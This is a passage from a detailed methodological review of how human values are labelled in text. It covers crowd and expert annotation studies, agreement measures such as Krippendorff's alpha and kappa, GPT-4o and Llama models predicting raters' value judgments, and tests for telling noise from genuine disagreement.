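Raters may also learn that marking fewer groups means less work. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), a study of how task design affects labels, cites survey research in which people gave wrong answers to avoid further questions. It also describes an experiment in which annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first, but 39.3% when it came after a question about offensive language. Since question order alone can change labels, a tree that skips questions could well affect value ratings too. The team could measure this by having some raters score a few hundred of the same posts on a flat list.

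### Training and gating

Before rating real posts, people practised on four invented ones, each written to make a particular value obvious. If they answered wrongly, they saw the correct answer and had to try again.

Participants then took a gating test with four more posts. An earlier study had found that these posts clearly did or did not express the values of self-directed action or face. Anyone who got fewer than two right had to stop. Two simple attention checks, such as typing a number shown in a picture, also removed careless participants.

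Screening people against correct answers is in some tension with studying how their answers differ. *Discipline and Label* (2024), a study of the social assumptions behind data labelling, describes two ways to design labelling tasks, one that encourages annotators' own judgments and one that constrains them as far as possible. Epstein and colleagues constrain people during training and then treat the remaining differences as meaningful.

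The screening could exclude people who read values differently. The "unambiguous" posts are those that earlier participants agreed about, so someone with an unusual but consistent idea of the value "face" might fail. Training may also shift people towards the researchers' reading before the measurement begins.

The gate probably excluded few such people, because it tested only two of the 19 values and required only two correct answers out of four. Someone guessing would pass 11 times in 16 if each question was effectively yes or no. The 153 people who started but did not finish or failed the attention checks made up 12% of the total, and the paper doesn't specify how many of them, if any, the gate stopped.

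If screening narrowed the group of raters, that would tend to increase agreement, so it can't explain why the remaining raters disagreed so much. A bigger worry is that some of the disagreement came from people who had misunderstood the task but passed the screening because it was lenient. The team could examine both problems by letting people who fail the screening continue, flagging their answers, and checking whether they apply their own interpretation consistently.

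### How far raters agreed

Two people who rated the same post had an average rank correlation of 0.201, where 1 means they ranked the values identically and 0 means their rankings were unrelated. One rater's correlation with the average of the post's other raters was higher, at 0.260. Averaging people's ratings evidently brings out some shared understanding, especially with more than three or four people.

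The rank correlation understates agreement between raters. Most values score 0 on most posts, so changing a single score can move a value past many others in the ranking. If two raters give every value 0, they agree completely, but their correlation is undefined, so the team leaves the pair out. The figure therefore can't be compared directly with ValueEval's alphas.

A simpler measure is the distance between one rater's score and the average of the others' scores. Over all values, it was 1.11 points on the 0-to-6 scale. The table gives this distance and the average scores for five values.

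| Value | Average score on posts GPT-4o chose for it | Average score on other posts | Distance of one rater from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal security | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Dominance | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Preservation of nature | 3.08 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Humility | 1.43 | 1.35 | 1.62 |
| Caring | 2.55 | 1.24 | 1.62 |

The team counts personal security and dominance among the values on which people agreed most. But raters seldom scored either value above 0, so the distances between their scores would be small even if they disagreed about every post that might express it. The result for nature is more convincing, because raters scored it high on some posts and low on others, yet their scores were still fairly close. By contrast, raters differed widely on humility, with little difference between the two sets of posts.

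Some raters disagreed because they were judging different things. For a post about a solar storm, one rater judged the act of posting and saw caring or universal concern in the decision to warn others. Another judged the subject, thought of the northern lights, and saw humility and an appreciation of nature. A question about what the post "reflects" allows both interpretations.

For eight of the 19 values, including achievement, stimulation and both kinds of security, raters who held the value more strongly were also more likely to see it in posts. Tests at the usual 5% level would find about one such link by chance alone. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people may project their values onto what they read, but the same analysis found many links between holding one value and seeing a different one, so projection can be only part of the explanation. Republicans were also more likely to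 see hedonism, stimulation, humility, nature and both forms of self-direction. Age made a detectable difference only for interpersonal conformity.

### Language models against individuals and the average

The team tested its models on 1,496 posts kept out of training. It started with GPT-4o as released, then trained it further on the 600 posts on which raters agreed most, out of 1,000 that each had more than six ratings. The model learned to predict the average score for each value, rounded to a whole number.

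| Compared with one rater's scores | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o as released | 0.165 |
| Another rater | 0.201 |
| Average of the post's other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on the 600 posts | 0.294 |
| The trained model adapted to the rater | 0.334 |

As released, GPT-4o agreed with people less than people agreed with one another. After further training, it did about as well as the average of eight or more raters.

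The trained model was also closer to the average scores than individual raters were, by 0.76 points to 1.11. This test is easier than it sounds, because a model can do well by predicting a middle score when raters disagree. Suppose three of six raters give a post 0 for humility and the other three give it 4. The average is 2, so a model that predicts 2 makes no error even though no rater chose that score, while each rater is 2.4 points from the average of the other five.

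The difference between agreeing with individuals and agreeing with the average matters if people use such scores to reorder their own feeds. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a system that lets them do this, with GPT-4o scoring posts on the same 19 values. If GPT-4o performs there as it did here, a user who asks for more caring will get posts that match their own idea of caring slightly less well than if a stranger had scored them. Another prompt or a newer model could change this result. *Measuring Human Value Expression in Social Media Texts* (Milkova and Rudnev, 2026) compares language models, prompts and instruction languages on non-English posts labelled with Schwartz's values.

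### Adapting the model to one rater

To adapt its predictions, the team needed a short set of questions that would show how people differ. It had 51 people rate the same 30 posts on all 19 values, giving 570 combinations of post and value. It then subtracted the average score for each combination, which left only the differences between people, and used principal component analysis to find the main patterns in those differences.

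The first 25 patterns explained 86% of the variation. With 51 people there can be at most 50 patterns, so the top 25 would explain at least half of the variation even if the differences were random. The team took the combination of post and value that stood out most in each pattern and made it a question. Two of the 25 questions ask how far the post "getting the nice plates out for the holidays" reflects novelty and pleasure.

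Every rater in the main study answered these questions. For each value, the team then trained a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each forest predicted the score a rater would give a post, using that rater's 25 answers and the trained GPT-4o's scores for the post.

The adapted model's correlation of 0.334 is 66% higher than the correlation between two raters, but most of the improvement came from training GPT-4o on the average scores, which raised its correlation from 0.165 to 0.294. Adaptation added another 0.04, and some of that may not be due to knowing the rater. The random forests learned from individual ratings of 3,000 posts, so they could also have corrected errors in GPT-4o's scores that were the same for everyone. Training random forests without the 25 answers would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

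The answers do seem to help. The random forests used them, although GPT-4o's score for the value in question was usually the most important input. Adaptation also changed the predictions most for humility, caring and dependability, the values on which raters differed most. None of the 25 questions is about humility, so adaptation had to work indirectly for that value. The gains were larger for men and Republicans, perhaps because the average scores matched their readings of the posts less well.

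Epstein and colleagues present the questionnaire as a way to make predictions for someone whose ratings the system has never seen, but their test doesn't quite establish this. They held out some posts for testing, and the same raters appear in both the training and test data. A set of 25 answers can be distinctive enough to identify someone, so the random forests could have learned some raters' habits from their other ratings. Holding out a few hundred raters entirely would show how well the questionnaire predicts the ratings of new people.

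## News and manifestos labelled by trained experts

Epstein and colleagues couldn't rule out that some of their raters disagreed because they had misunderstood the values. People who study values for a living should misunderstand them less often, so if misunderstanding is the main cause of disagreement, they should agree with each other much more than crowd workers do.

*ValuesML* (Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a corpus of 2,648 political texts, divided into 74,231 sentences, which researchers who study values labelled with Schwartz's 19 values. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the project from May 2023 to April 2024 to produce labels for training software that detects values in the news.

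### Articles picked for their values

The corpus contains 2,354 news articles and 294 excerpts from the manifestos of 70 parties. The texts are in Bulgarian, Dutch, English, French, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian and Turkish.

The articles came from Europe Media Monitor, a European Commission service that collects online news. For each of the seven EU languages, the team drew 32,500 articles at random and kept those tagged with one of seven topics, such as immigration, health or defence. For each topic, it then drew 75 articles from mainstream outlets and ten from outlets that fact-checkers had linked to disinformation. This gave about 600 articles per language, from which the language lead, the scholar in charge of that language, chose up to 300 that looked "value-laden".

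This last step spared the experts from reading many texts without identifiable values, since earlier work had found values in only about a third of texts. It also means the corpus can't be used to measure how often newspapers express values.

Even in these texts, some values are very rare. Societal security appears in 8.6% of sentences and humility in 0.2%, or about 150 sentences, according to slides by Touché (2024), the workshop that later used the corpus for a competition.

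### Marking the words, the value and its attainment

Reitis-Münstermann, Schulze Brock and colleagues (2024), in *Values in News and Political Manifestos*, set out the instructions. Each annotation has three steps.

1. The annotator highlights the words that express a value, leaving out whatever isn't needed. The highlighted span should normally stay within one sentence.
2. The annotator chooses one of the 19 values. If several seem to fit, the most prominent one wins, and only equally prominent values may share a span.
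3. The annotator marks the value as attained, constrained or undecided, depending on whether the events described help to fulfil it.

Annotators label what the text expresses, regardless of what they or its author believe. For example, they label the false claim that vitamin C prevents COVID infection "security: personal, attained", because they are not supposed to check facts.

The third step separates a loss to a value, which can count as "constrained", from irrelevance. ValueEval's labels give both a 0.

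The "attained" label covers demands for a value as well as successes in achieving it. For example, "We need to do more to protect the environment" counts as attained because it calls for the value, even though it implies that people have done too little so far. Scharfbillig and colleagues found more attained than constrained labels for every basic value except security. They attribute this partly to the guidelines, which favour "attained" in doubtful cases.

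### A sentence about honey

The guidelines include the sentence "The traditional method to produce honey is much better for the environment."

One annotator might highlight the whole sentence, choose "universalism: nature" and mark it as attained because the method helps the environment. A second might highlight the same words but choose "tradition", also attained, because the sentence is positive about an old practice.

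The sentence then goes to a curator, an experienced values scholar who produces the final version. Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues consider nature the main value here but think tradition is defensible. They advise the curator to keep both.

The competition page, Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024*, shows how the result is stored. Each sentence has 38 columns, two for each value. For the honey sentence, "nature attained" and "tradition attained" contain 1 and the other 36 contain 0. An undecided value would have 0.5 in both its columns.

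The agreement statistics, however, count such a sentence as a disagreement between the two annotators, even though the project accepts both of their answers.

### A year of training and meetings

The team recruited its experts through an open call and existing research networks. Candidates needed research experience with values and high proficiency in one of the nine languages. There were 66 annotators and 21 curators. Fifteen of the curators also annotated, but they never curated their own work. The experts ranged from researchers to research assistants and students, according to Knowledge4Policy's *ValuesML*, the Commission's project page.

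Annotators first read the guide and then practised on flashcards, each with a sentence and several candidate values. The cards had four levels of difficulty, and the English set contained 238 cards. The team revised or dropped sentences it could not agree on, so annotators did not practise on the cases that the experts had disagreed on. Finally, everyone labelled Ursula von der Leyen's 2022 State of the Union speech and discussed the results within their language group.

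Throughout the project, language leads brought difficult cases to a weekly meeting with the core team. The team added its decisions to the guidelines, so the guidelines changed while labelling was under way.

Of the texts, 82% had two annotators and 12% had one. The remaining 6% presumably had three or more. Scharfbillig and colleagues report an average of 41 texts per annotator, but this seems to count each text only once. With second readings included, the average is nearly 80. Each language had only a few annotators, from four for Dutch to ten for English and German.

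### How curators settled conflicts

When annotators had marked the same words with the same value and attainment, the software accepted the label. When no annotator had marked anything in a sentence, it normally counted as having no value, although a curator could add one. Curators decided all other cases, with the guidelines and earlier decisions to guide them. They could choose one of the labels, keep several, change the span or delete the annotation.

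ValuesML keeps sentences that its annotators disagreed on, whereas ValueNet filtered out scenarios that split its workers, so ValuesML is a fairer sample of difficult text. But the label on a contested sentence can depend on a single curator, who saw the annotators' answers before deciding. Scharfbillig and colleagues acknowledge that curators may have introduced their own biases. The main text of their paper reports no test in which two curators independently settled the same conflicts, so the consistency of the final labels is unknown. Having a second curator review a hundred texts from each language would give a reasonable estimate of that consistency.

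### Keeping nine languages consistent

All the language groups used the same guide, and their leads attended the same meetings. To compare labels across languages, the team machine-translated the highlighted spans into English, grouped those that shared at least half their words, and flagged the groups with differing labels. The leads for those languages then reviewed the flagged groups together.

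The example group that Scharfbillig and colleagues print suggests that this check was rather weak. It includes a Greek passage about Erdoğan's closeness to Putin (power: dominance), a German one about bringing Putin and Zelenskyy together (universalism: tolerance) and a Dutch one about a politician's relatives (tradition). These passages have little in common apart from mentioning politicians, so their labels should differ. The paper doesn't report how many labels the review changed.

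Annotators in every group labelled the training speech in their own language. An agreement score across the nine versions would have been a better test because it measures consistency directly, but the paper's main text doesn't give one.

### How far the experts agreed

Before curation, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.486 for the 19 values. When the team merged these into Schwartz's original ten, alpha rose to 0.546. Both figures are below 0.667, which researchers often treat as the minimum for reliable labels.

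| Language | Annotators | Alpha, ten values | Alpha, 19 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 5 | 0.696 | 0.680 |
| French | 6 | 0.685 | 0.656 |
| Italian | 8 | 0.610 | 0.609 |
| Hebrew | 9 | 0.557 | 0.533 |
| Bulgarian | 5 | 0.495 | 0.473 |
| Turkish | 9 | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Dutch | 4 | 0.411 | 0.380 |
| English | 10 | 0.409 | 0.371 |
| German | 10 | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| All | 66 | 0.546 | 0.486 |

An alpha of 0.486 means that two experts chose the same value a little over half the time, assuming they would agree about one time in ten by chance.

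That figure covers only spans where the two annotators' highlighting overlapped by at least half of the words. If one expert saw a value in a sentence and the other saw none, the sentence did not enter the calculation. Alpha therefore measures whether experts who marked the same passage gave it the same label, but does not measure how often they agreed that a value was present.

Alpha stayed fairly stable within each language group throughout the project. The weekly meetings may have kept the groups from drifting apart, but they didn't noticeably increase agreement among annotators. More meetings of the same kind would probably not have removed the remaining disagreement.

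The gap between languages is harder to explain, because each group read different texts. The Greek and French groups may have benefited from close contact among their own members. Knowledge4Policy lists five annotators and curators at the Greek research centre Demokritos and four at one school of political studies in Grenoble, but not which languages they worked on. Close colleagues may agree more because they discuss the values and understand them better, or because they pick up the same habits, and a high alpha is consistent with either explanation.

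### Which values experts confuse

Scharfbillig and colleagues report no alpha for individual values in their main text, and no table of which labels annotators confused with each other. Merging the 19 values into ten raised alpha only slightly, from 0.486 to 0.546. If experts had mostly confused the two kinds of security, or the three kinds of universalism, merging would have removed most of their disagreements, so most disagreements must have been between different basic values.

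The only disagreement the paper prints is of this kind. It concerns a sentence about a change to driving tests that would provide more qualified drivers to get children to school safely. One expert labelled it "universalism: concern" and the other "security: societal". The guidelines distinguish these two by motive. Concern is about helping people out of empathy or justice, and societal security is about averting danger. The sentence mentions children and safety but no motive, so either label is defensible.

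Conformity, tradition and benevolence lie between universalism and security on Schwartz's circle. The circle predicts that annotators will hesitate between values with similar motives, but political texts often describe a policy without its motive, and one policy can serve values that are far apart on the circle.

The guidelines also warn about other pairs:

| Pair | How annotators should tell them apart |
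|---|---|
| Security: personal / security: societal | Individuals, family and friends, or a social group and society at large |
| Benevolence: caring / universalism: concern | People close to someone, or people in general |
| Achievement / power: resources | Performance, or money and other resources |
| Stimulation / hedonism | Novelty and risk, or pleasure |
| Universalism: tolerance / universalism: concern | Harmony for its own sake, or protection of the weak |

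The guide is based on real cases, and its warnings show which mistakes the team expected, but not how often annotators made each one.

The rule of choosing the most prominent value also affected which values appear together. Conformity and tradition appear in the same sentence only a third as often as chance would predict, even though they share a wedge of Schwartz's circle. Conformity and self-direction, which are opposites, appear together about two thirds as often as chance would predict. A likely reason is that annotators choose between similar values, so one who chooses conformity leaves out tradition. Researchers who use these labels to test Schwartz's circle need to allow for this.

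### What a comparison with crowd workers can show

The experts' alpha of 0.486 is almost the same as the 0.49 of ValueEval's first round, but the tasks and measures differed, so this doesn't show that expertise makes no difference. ValueEval's workers judged short arguments against 54 values one by one, while the experts read whole articles, found the relevant words themselves and chose among 19 values. Unlike the experts' alpha, ValueEval's also counts it as disagreement when one worker saw a value and another did not.

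Expertise, training and a year of discussion were not enough to produce high agreement on this kind of text, so misunderstanding by untrained people can't fully explain disagreement about values.

Scharfbillig and colleagues put the experts' advantage at about 0.10 to 0.11 in alpha, citing a 2023 study by Milkova, Rudnev and Okolskaya of Russian social media posts. The range among ValuesML's own language groups, from 0.340 to 0.680, is about three times as large. A fairer test would give crowd workers the same sentences and guidelines as the experts.

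Experts' labels may also depend less on their own values than lay raters' labels do. A supplementary analysis found only weak and unsystematic links between the annotators' value priorities and their labels, whereas Epstein and colleagues found links for eight values. Training may help people set their own values aside, but 66 annotators across nine languages are also too few to reveal a modest effect.

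### The 2024 competition and access to the labels

The corpus became the dataset for ValueEval'24, a competition held with the CLEF conference in September 2024. Teams had to detect the values in each sentence and decide whether the sentence attained or constrained them. The best model reached an average F1 of 0.39 on detecting values, according to Touché. In *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) merged the "attained" and "constrained" labels to train their classifiers.

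Scharfbillig and colleagues used the winning model to estimate the values in party manifestos. Ecological parties scored highest on nature and conservative parties on tradition, which the researchers treat as tentative support for the dataset. The test was easy to pass, since almost any sensible labelling would connect ecological parties with nature. It also checked a model's predictions rather than the experts' labels.

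Anyone who wants to check those labels directly must apply for access to the files, according to the record for *Touché24-ValueEval* (2024), although Knowledge4Policy describes the full dataset as "available for free". Users may work with the data only for scientific research on detecting human values and may not redistribute it, partly because the texts may contain other people's copyrighted material. A critic who found mistakes could describe them but not publish a corrected copy, and readers who wanted to judge the corrections in context would have to apply too.

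The files that Touché describes contain the curated labels for whole sentences, but not the highlighted spans or each annotator's answers. An approved researcher could therefore dispute a final label but could not recalculate alpha or try another way of settling conflicts. Researchers also need to check which version they have, because the release announced in Kiesel (2024), *ValueEval'24 dataset release (version 2024-02-13)*, had only 67,352 sentences.

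The guidelines are public, so another team could apply them to texts it is free to share, and then publish every annotator's answers. That would test how well the method works, but not whether the labels in ValuesML are right.

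## What the agreement figures show about noise and real disagreement

The tasks differ across all these corpora, not only between ValuesML's experts and ValueEval's crowd workers, so their agreement figures cannot be compared directly. The table lists the main figures and adds two smaller studies: *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, with 1,000 Russian texts, and *Taking a SEAT*, with 50 answers from a Dutch energy survey.

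| Corpus | What annotators did | People per text | Agreement | What to bear in mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueNet | Chose one of three answers about one value | 4 | 64.9%; kappa 0.48 | Measured before the vote filter |
| ValueEval, first round | Answered yes or no for each of 54 values | 3 | Alpha 0.49 | Average over the values |
| ValueEval, extended | The same | 3 | Alpha 0.41 | May cover all arguments or only new ones |
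| ValuePrism | Approved or rejected GPT-4's entries | 3 | All three approved 91%; kappa 0.04 | Nearly every answer was "yes" |
| *Whose Values?* | Scored 19 values from 0 to 6 | About 6 | Rank correlation 0.201 | Omits pairs in which a rater scored every value 0 |
| ValuesML | Marked words and chose among 19 values | Usually 2 | Alpha 0.486 | Omits passages that only one expert marked |
| *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* | Picked one of ten values | 2 | 62.4%; kappa 0.58 | Only texts on which two models agreed |
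| *Taking a SEAT* | Chose any of 54 values, later grouped into 20 | 5 | Kappa 0.014 | Only 50 texts |

The ranking of the corpora by agreement depends on the measure. ValuePrism's approval rate and kappa imply that two of its workers gave the same answer about 94% of the time, compared with 64.9% for ValueNet and 62.4% for the Russian texts. Kappa reverses this order, putting the Russian texts first and ValuePrism last, because it corrects for chance agreement, and two people who each say "yes" to 97% of entries would agree 94% of the time by chance.

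Kappa and alpha correct for agreement by chance, but not for how the question affects agreement. ValuePrism's workers had to accept an entry if somebody else could find it reasonable, which made disagreement less likely than in *Taking a SEAT*, where annotators were told that their judgments should reflect their individual perspectives. Removing unclear texts before measuring agreement also raises the figure, even with the same annotators.

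A single overall figure can also hide large differences between values. Homayounirad and colleagues calculated a separate Fleiss' kappa for each value category in the argument data, using the four workers whose assignments overlapped most. Agreement was substantial for "benevolence: dependability" but only fair for achievement, societal security and universal concern. For reasons like this, James (2026) recommends publishing confidence intervals and an analysis of disagreement patterns in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures.

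### When a value is rare

Suppose two annotators each tick a value for 5% of texts and alpha is 0.41, as in the extended ValueEval collection. If they ticked at random, they would disagree on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of texts. An alpha of 0.41 means they actually disagree on 59% of that number, or 5.6% of texts, and agree on the other 94.4%.

Out of 1,000 texts, their answers look like this:

| | Second annotator ticks | Second annotator doesn't tick |
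|---|---|---|
| First annotator ticks | 22 | 28 |
| First annotator doesn't tick | 28 | 922 |

When the first annotator ticks the value, the second also ticks it in only 22 of 50 cases, or 44%. In general, this share equals *p* + alpha × (1 − *p*), where *p* is how often each annotator ticks the value. For a rare value, the share is therefore only slightly higher than alpha.

The 94.4% comes almost entirely from texts that neither person ticked.

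Neither percentage shows what mistakes the annotators are making, if any. Suppose every text has a correct label. The value might apply to 114 of the 1,000 texts, with each annotator noticing it in 44% of them and never ticking it by mistake. Or it might apply to 21 texts, with each annotator noticing it in all of them and wrongly ticking it for 3% of the rest. If the annotators' errors are independent, both cases produce the table above.

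A third annotator makes it possible to tell the two apart:

| Ticks from three annotators | Texts if annotators overlook the value | Texts if annotators over-apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 10 | 21 |
| Two | 37 | 2 |
| One | 47 | 82 |

The difference matters when a team merges the answers by majority vote. If annotators over-apply the value, the vote works very well, keeping all 21 true cases and adding only two false ones. If they overlook the value, the merged labels include only 47 of the 114 true cases and mark the other 67 as not involving it. Researchers who have only the merged labels can't tell whether annotators over-applied the value or overlooked it.

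### Four agreement figures from the same answers

The Russian study, from July 2026, shows how much the counting rule can change the result. Its texts came from a pool of 70,649, most of them about sensitive topics or flagged as inappropriate. ValueLlama, a language model trained to recognise values, labelled the pool, and GPT-4.1-mini independently labelled 43,165 of the texts. Both models assigned the same value to 14,516 of these, about a third. For each of Schwartz's ten values, the team kept 100 of the highest-scoring texts and used the value both models had assigned as the reference label.

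Twelve people then labelled the texts, two per text. They had a guide with definitions and examples. The published percentages make it possible to work out what happened on all 1,000 texts:

| The two people's choices | Texts |
|---|---|
| Both chose the reference label | 611 |
| One chose it and the other didn't | 339 |
| Both chose the same other value | 13 |
| They chose two different values, neither of them the reference | 37 |

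These answers produce four quite different figures:

- At least one person supported the reference label for 95.0% of texts (611 + 339).
- Individual judgments matched it 78.1% of the time (two matches on 611 texts and one on 339, out of 2,000 judgments).
- The two people matched each other on 62.4% of texts (611 + 13).
- Both matched the reference on 61.1%.

*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* presents the 95.0% as independent human support for the labels, but for 339 of those 950 texts, one of the two people chose a different value. The "at least one" standard also gets easier to meet as more people read each text, because each person is another chance for a match. The 78.1% is a better guide to how often a person who reads one of these texts would choose its label, and the 62.4% to how often two such people would agree with each other.

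When one person failed to match the reference, the other was hardly more likely to fail too, which is a clue about the cause of the disagreement. If each person had a 78% chance of matching the reference regardless of the text, both would match on 60.9% of texts and at least one on 95.2%. The actual figures are almost identical, at 61.1% and 95.0%.

The figures would look different if disagreement were confined to a group of ambiguous texts. Suppose people were equally likely to choose the reference value or a neighbouring one on 44% of the texts, and the rest were clear to everyone. Individuals would still match the reference 78% of the time, but both people would match it on 67% of texts. The results fit better with slips or personal habits that affect all the texts, or with a mild ambiguity that nearly all of them share. The selection of texts probably contributed, because the team kept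 only those on which two models agreed, which removed many ambiguous ones. Agreement on ordinary Russian posts would probably be lower.

### Telling the causes apart

Two annotators can disagree because one made a mistake, two value categories are hard to separate, the text leaves out a fact, or both read the text carefully but interpreted it differently. A team can test for each cause.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
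|---|---|---|
| Slips and fatigue | Ask the same person again after a month or more | People often contradict their own earlier answers |
| Adjacent categories | Merge neighbouring values and recalculate alpha | Alpha rises sharply |
| Missing context | Give the missing fact to a random half of the annotators | That half agrees more than the other |
| Different careful readings | Show annotators each other's reasons and ask them to reconsider | They keep their own answers and accept the others as reasonable |

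Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) express these distinctions statistically in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*. They write the answer that annotator *i* intends to give for text *j* as μ*ⱼ* + δ*ᵢⱼ*, where μ*ⱼ* is the meaning that people share and δ*ᵢⱼ* is the annotator's personal reading. The recorded answer also depends on how hard the text is for everyone, the annotator's consistent habits, such as strictness or leniency, and slips that vary between occasions. Confusable categories and missing context would both make a text hard for everyone, so distinguishing them requires the separate tests in the table.

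Asking the same people to label the same texts again shows how much of the disagreement comes from answers that change from day to day. ValueEval's workers agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.41. If they agreed with their own earlier answers no better than that, unstable answers would be enough to explain all the disagreement between them. If they agreed with themselves at 0.82, the estimated agreement between two workers' settled views would be 0.5 (0.41 divided by 0.82), and the gap between that and perfect agreement would come from lasting differences between people. The second round should come much later, because workers who remember their first answers will seem more consistent than they are.

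This test would cost only about $490 in wages if 27 workers each labeled 50 arguments a second time, at the speed and pay of ValueEval's first round. The work would take 60 hours in total.

Studies of other labelling tasks suggest that people contradict themselves a good deal. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rated the subjectivity of 250 texts a second time, and their new scores correlated with their old ones at only 0.579 and 0.419. Their second-round scores correlated more strongly with each other, at 0.678. They may have worked more carefully the second time or come to understand the scale in the same way, so differences between an annotator's first and second scores can reflect learning as well as mistakes.

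In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and named the function of each, then repeated the work months later. The expert cut the texts in much the same places the second time but named the functions differently. One expert is too few to generalize from, but people who label values may show a similar pattern, reliably noticing that a sentence appeals to some value but changing their mind about which one.

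Slips are harder to study by comparing different people at different times. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.98 for tweets that annotators labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 for tweets labelled more than a day apart. However, annotators chose when to work, and they spread later batches over more days because of academic pressure, so the gap could reflect tiredness or harder batches instead of the passage of time. Annotators who labelled the same tweet within a minute may also have been talking to each other.

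**Adjacent categories.** In ValuesML, merging values barely raised agreement (alpha). In the Russian study, 20 language models also labelled the texts. When they made errors, they chose a value next to the reference label on Schwartz's circle 50.9% of the time, compared with the 24.4% expected from their general label preferences. They confused stimulation and hedonism about equally in both directions, which suggests a blurred boundary. But they confused universalism and benevolence mostly in one direction, labelling 29.5% of universalism texts as benevolence and only 2.9% of benevolence texts as universalism.

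A one-way error like this needs a different remedy. A team could merge stimulation and hedonism and lose few distinctions that annotators can reliably make, but merging universalism with benevolence would hide the error. The models tended to treat concern for everyone as care for particular people, so a clearer instruction about who benefits might fix it. The study's materials include both human labels for each text, so other researchers can check whether people make the same one-way error.

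**Missing context.** For the Reddit title about the Spotify account, a team could tell half the annotators that the ex had been paying and see whether they agree more with each other about the ban than those who saw only the title. If they still disagree, the missing fact was not the main problem. An "it depends" option, like ValuePrism's "either", would also help find such texts without anyone having to guess which facts are missing.

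*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to this test, though on a different task. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences, judged whether one sentence in each pair follows from the other, and wrote a reason for each label. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and reasons without names and judged whether each reason made sense.

The annotators upheld 88.57% of their own 1,933 explanations. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues dropped the ones that annotators had not upheld, alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50. It reached 0.69 when they instead kept only explanations that most of the other annotators accepted. The first increase is good evidence that some of the disagreement came from answers the annotators themselves considered wrong on review, although some people may have changed their minds after reading the other explanations. The second is less informative,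 because removing answers that other annotators reject will almost always raise agreement.

After annotators withdrew the labels they no longer believed in, the sentence pairs still had an average of 1.5 different labels each. Annotators had given reasons for these remaining labels and later stood by them, so the differences are more likely to reflect real disagreement than any that a single round of voting can identify.

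Applying their model to the same data gave Chew and colleagues mixed evidence for their conclusion that personal interpretation describes the data better than a single shared truth. They expect personal interpretation to produce large differences between the people who wrote the labels and between particular pairs of writers and judges, with much smaller differences between texts. But the variance between texts was 0.94, against 0.23 for pairs and 0.02 for writers. The largest variance, 1.16, was between judges, and a judge can differ from colleagues simply by being stricter. The study also had only four annotators. Chew and colleagues note that two people may consistently agree because they share a shortcut rather than a way of understanding the text.

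### Predicting where annotators will disagree

Homayounirad and colleagues try to predict disagreement. A team could use their program to find arguments that need more annotators, and the moderator of a public debate could use it to see where participants may misunderstand each other. They used answers from the four workers described above, for the eight value categories that workers chose most often. They counted an argument as "subjective" for a category if the four workers did not all give the same answer.

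They compared two ways of predicting whether workers would disagree. The indirect approach predicted each worker's labels and then checked whether the predictions differed. The direct approach trained a model to predict disagreement itself. They tried both with BERT, a language model from 2018, and with the larger Llama-3.1-8B.

| Approach | Best average F1 |
|---|---|
| Predict each worker's labels, then compare them | 0.36 |
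| Guess at random | 0.51 |
| Predict disagreement directly, with BERT | 0.71 |
| Predict disagreement directly, with Llama | 0.80 |

With the indirect approach, one wrong prediction is enough to create a false disagreement. If four workers agree and the program predicts each worker's label correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, it will report a disagreement 34% of the time.

But the comparison in the table isn't quite fair, because the team balanced the data only for the direct approach, by paraphrasing examples from the smaller class. Random guessing had a precision of 0.53, so about half the examples used to score it were disagreements. If the indirect approach was tested on unbalanced data in which, say, a quarter of the examples were disagreements, random guessing would score about 0.33, and the indirect approach's 0.36 would be slightly better than chance. The paper also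 doesn't make clear whether the paraphrasing came before the split into training and test data. If it did, the direct models may have trained on reworded versions of their test arguments, and their score of 0.80 would be too high.

If the direct result holds up, it shows that the workers' disagreement depends on the text, since no program could predict purely random slips from the wording. It doesn't show that the workers had different careful readings, because slips can depend on the text too. A worker can overlook a value only where it is present, so a program that learns to spot possible cases of achievement will also find the arguments where somebody overlooked it. Homayounirad and colleagues acknowledge that their "subjective" labels mix noise with real differences.

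They suggest that achievement is more subjective because it depends on personal goals, while universalism rests on principles that more people share. Their kappas give this little support, since agreement was only fair for both universal concern and achievement.

### Predicting how one person reads a text

*Taking a SEAT* tests whether a language model can learn how a person interprets values in text from that person's other labels. Five computer science students from Europe read 50 answers in which residents of a Dutch municipality justified their choices on energy policy. Each student labelled the values in every answer, as well as its sentiment, emotions, arguments and topic (SEAT).

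The students agreed fairly well on topics, with a kappa of 0.514, but their kappa on values was 0.0144, almost exactly what guessing would produce. They had been told that their judgments were subjective, and the paper mentions no training like that given to ValuesML's experts. The low agreement on values is therefore probably because the students understood the task differently, as well as because they read the answers differently.

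The team then asked Llama-3.1-8B to predict the values each student had chosen. Averaged over the five students, the results were:

| What the model saw | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Only the text and the list of values | 0.217 |
| Also the student's four other labels for that text | 0.236 |
| Also nine similar texts with the student's labels | 0.351 |

The best single result was an F1 of 0.444, for a student who already knew more about value theory. That is still low, because a model with that score misses many of the student's choices, adds many that the student didn't make, or both.

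Most of the improvement came from the nine similar texts. According to the paper's appendix, these examples also included the values the student had chosen, so the model may have learned more from those choices than from the sentiment or emotion labels. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the model scored hardly better than the baseline when the examples combined value labels with only one other kind of label. For example, it averaged 0.230 with nine similar texts that had value and sentiment labels. A run with only the value labels would settle the question.

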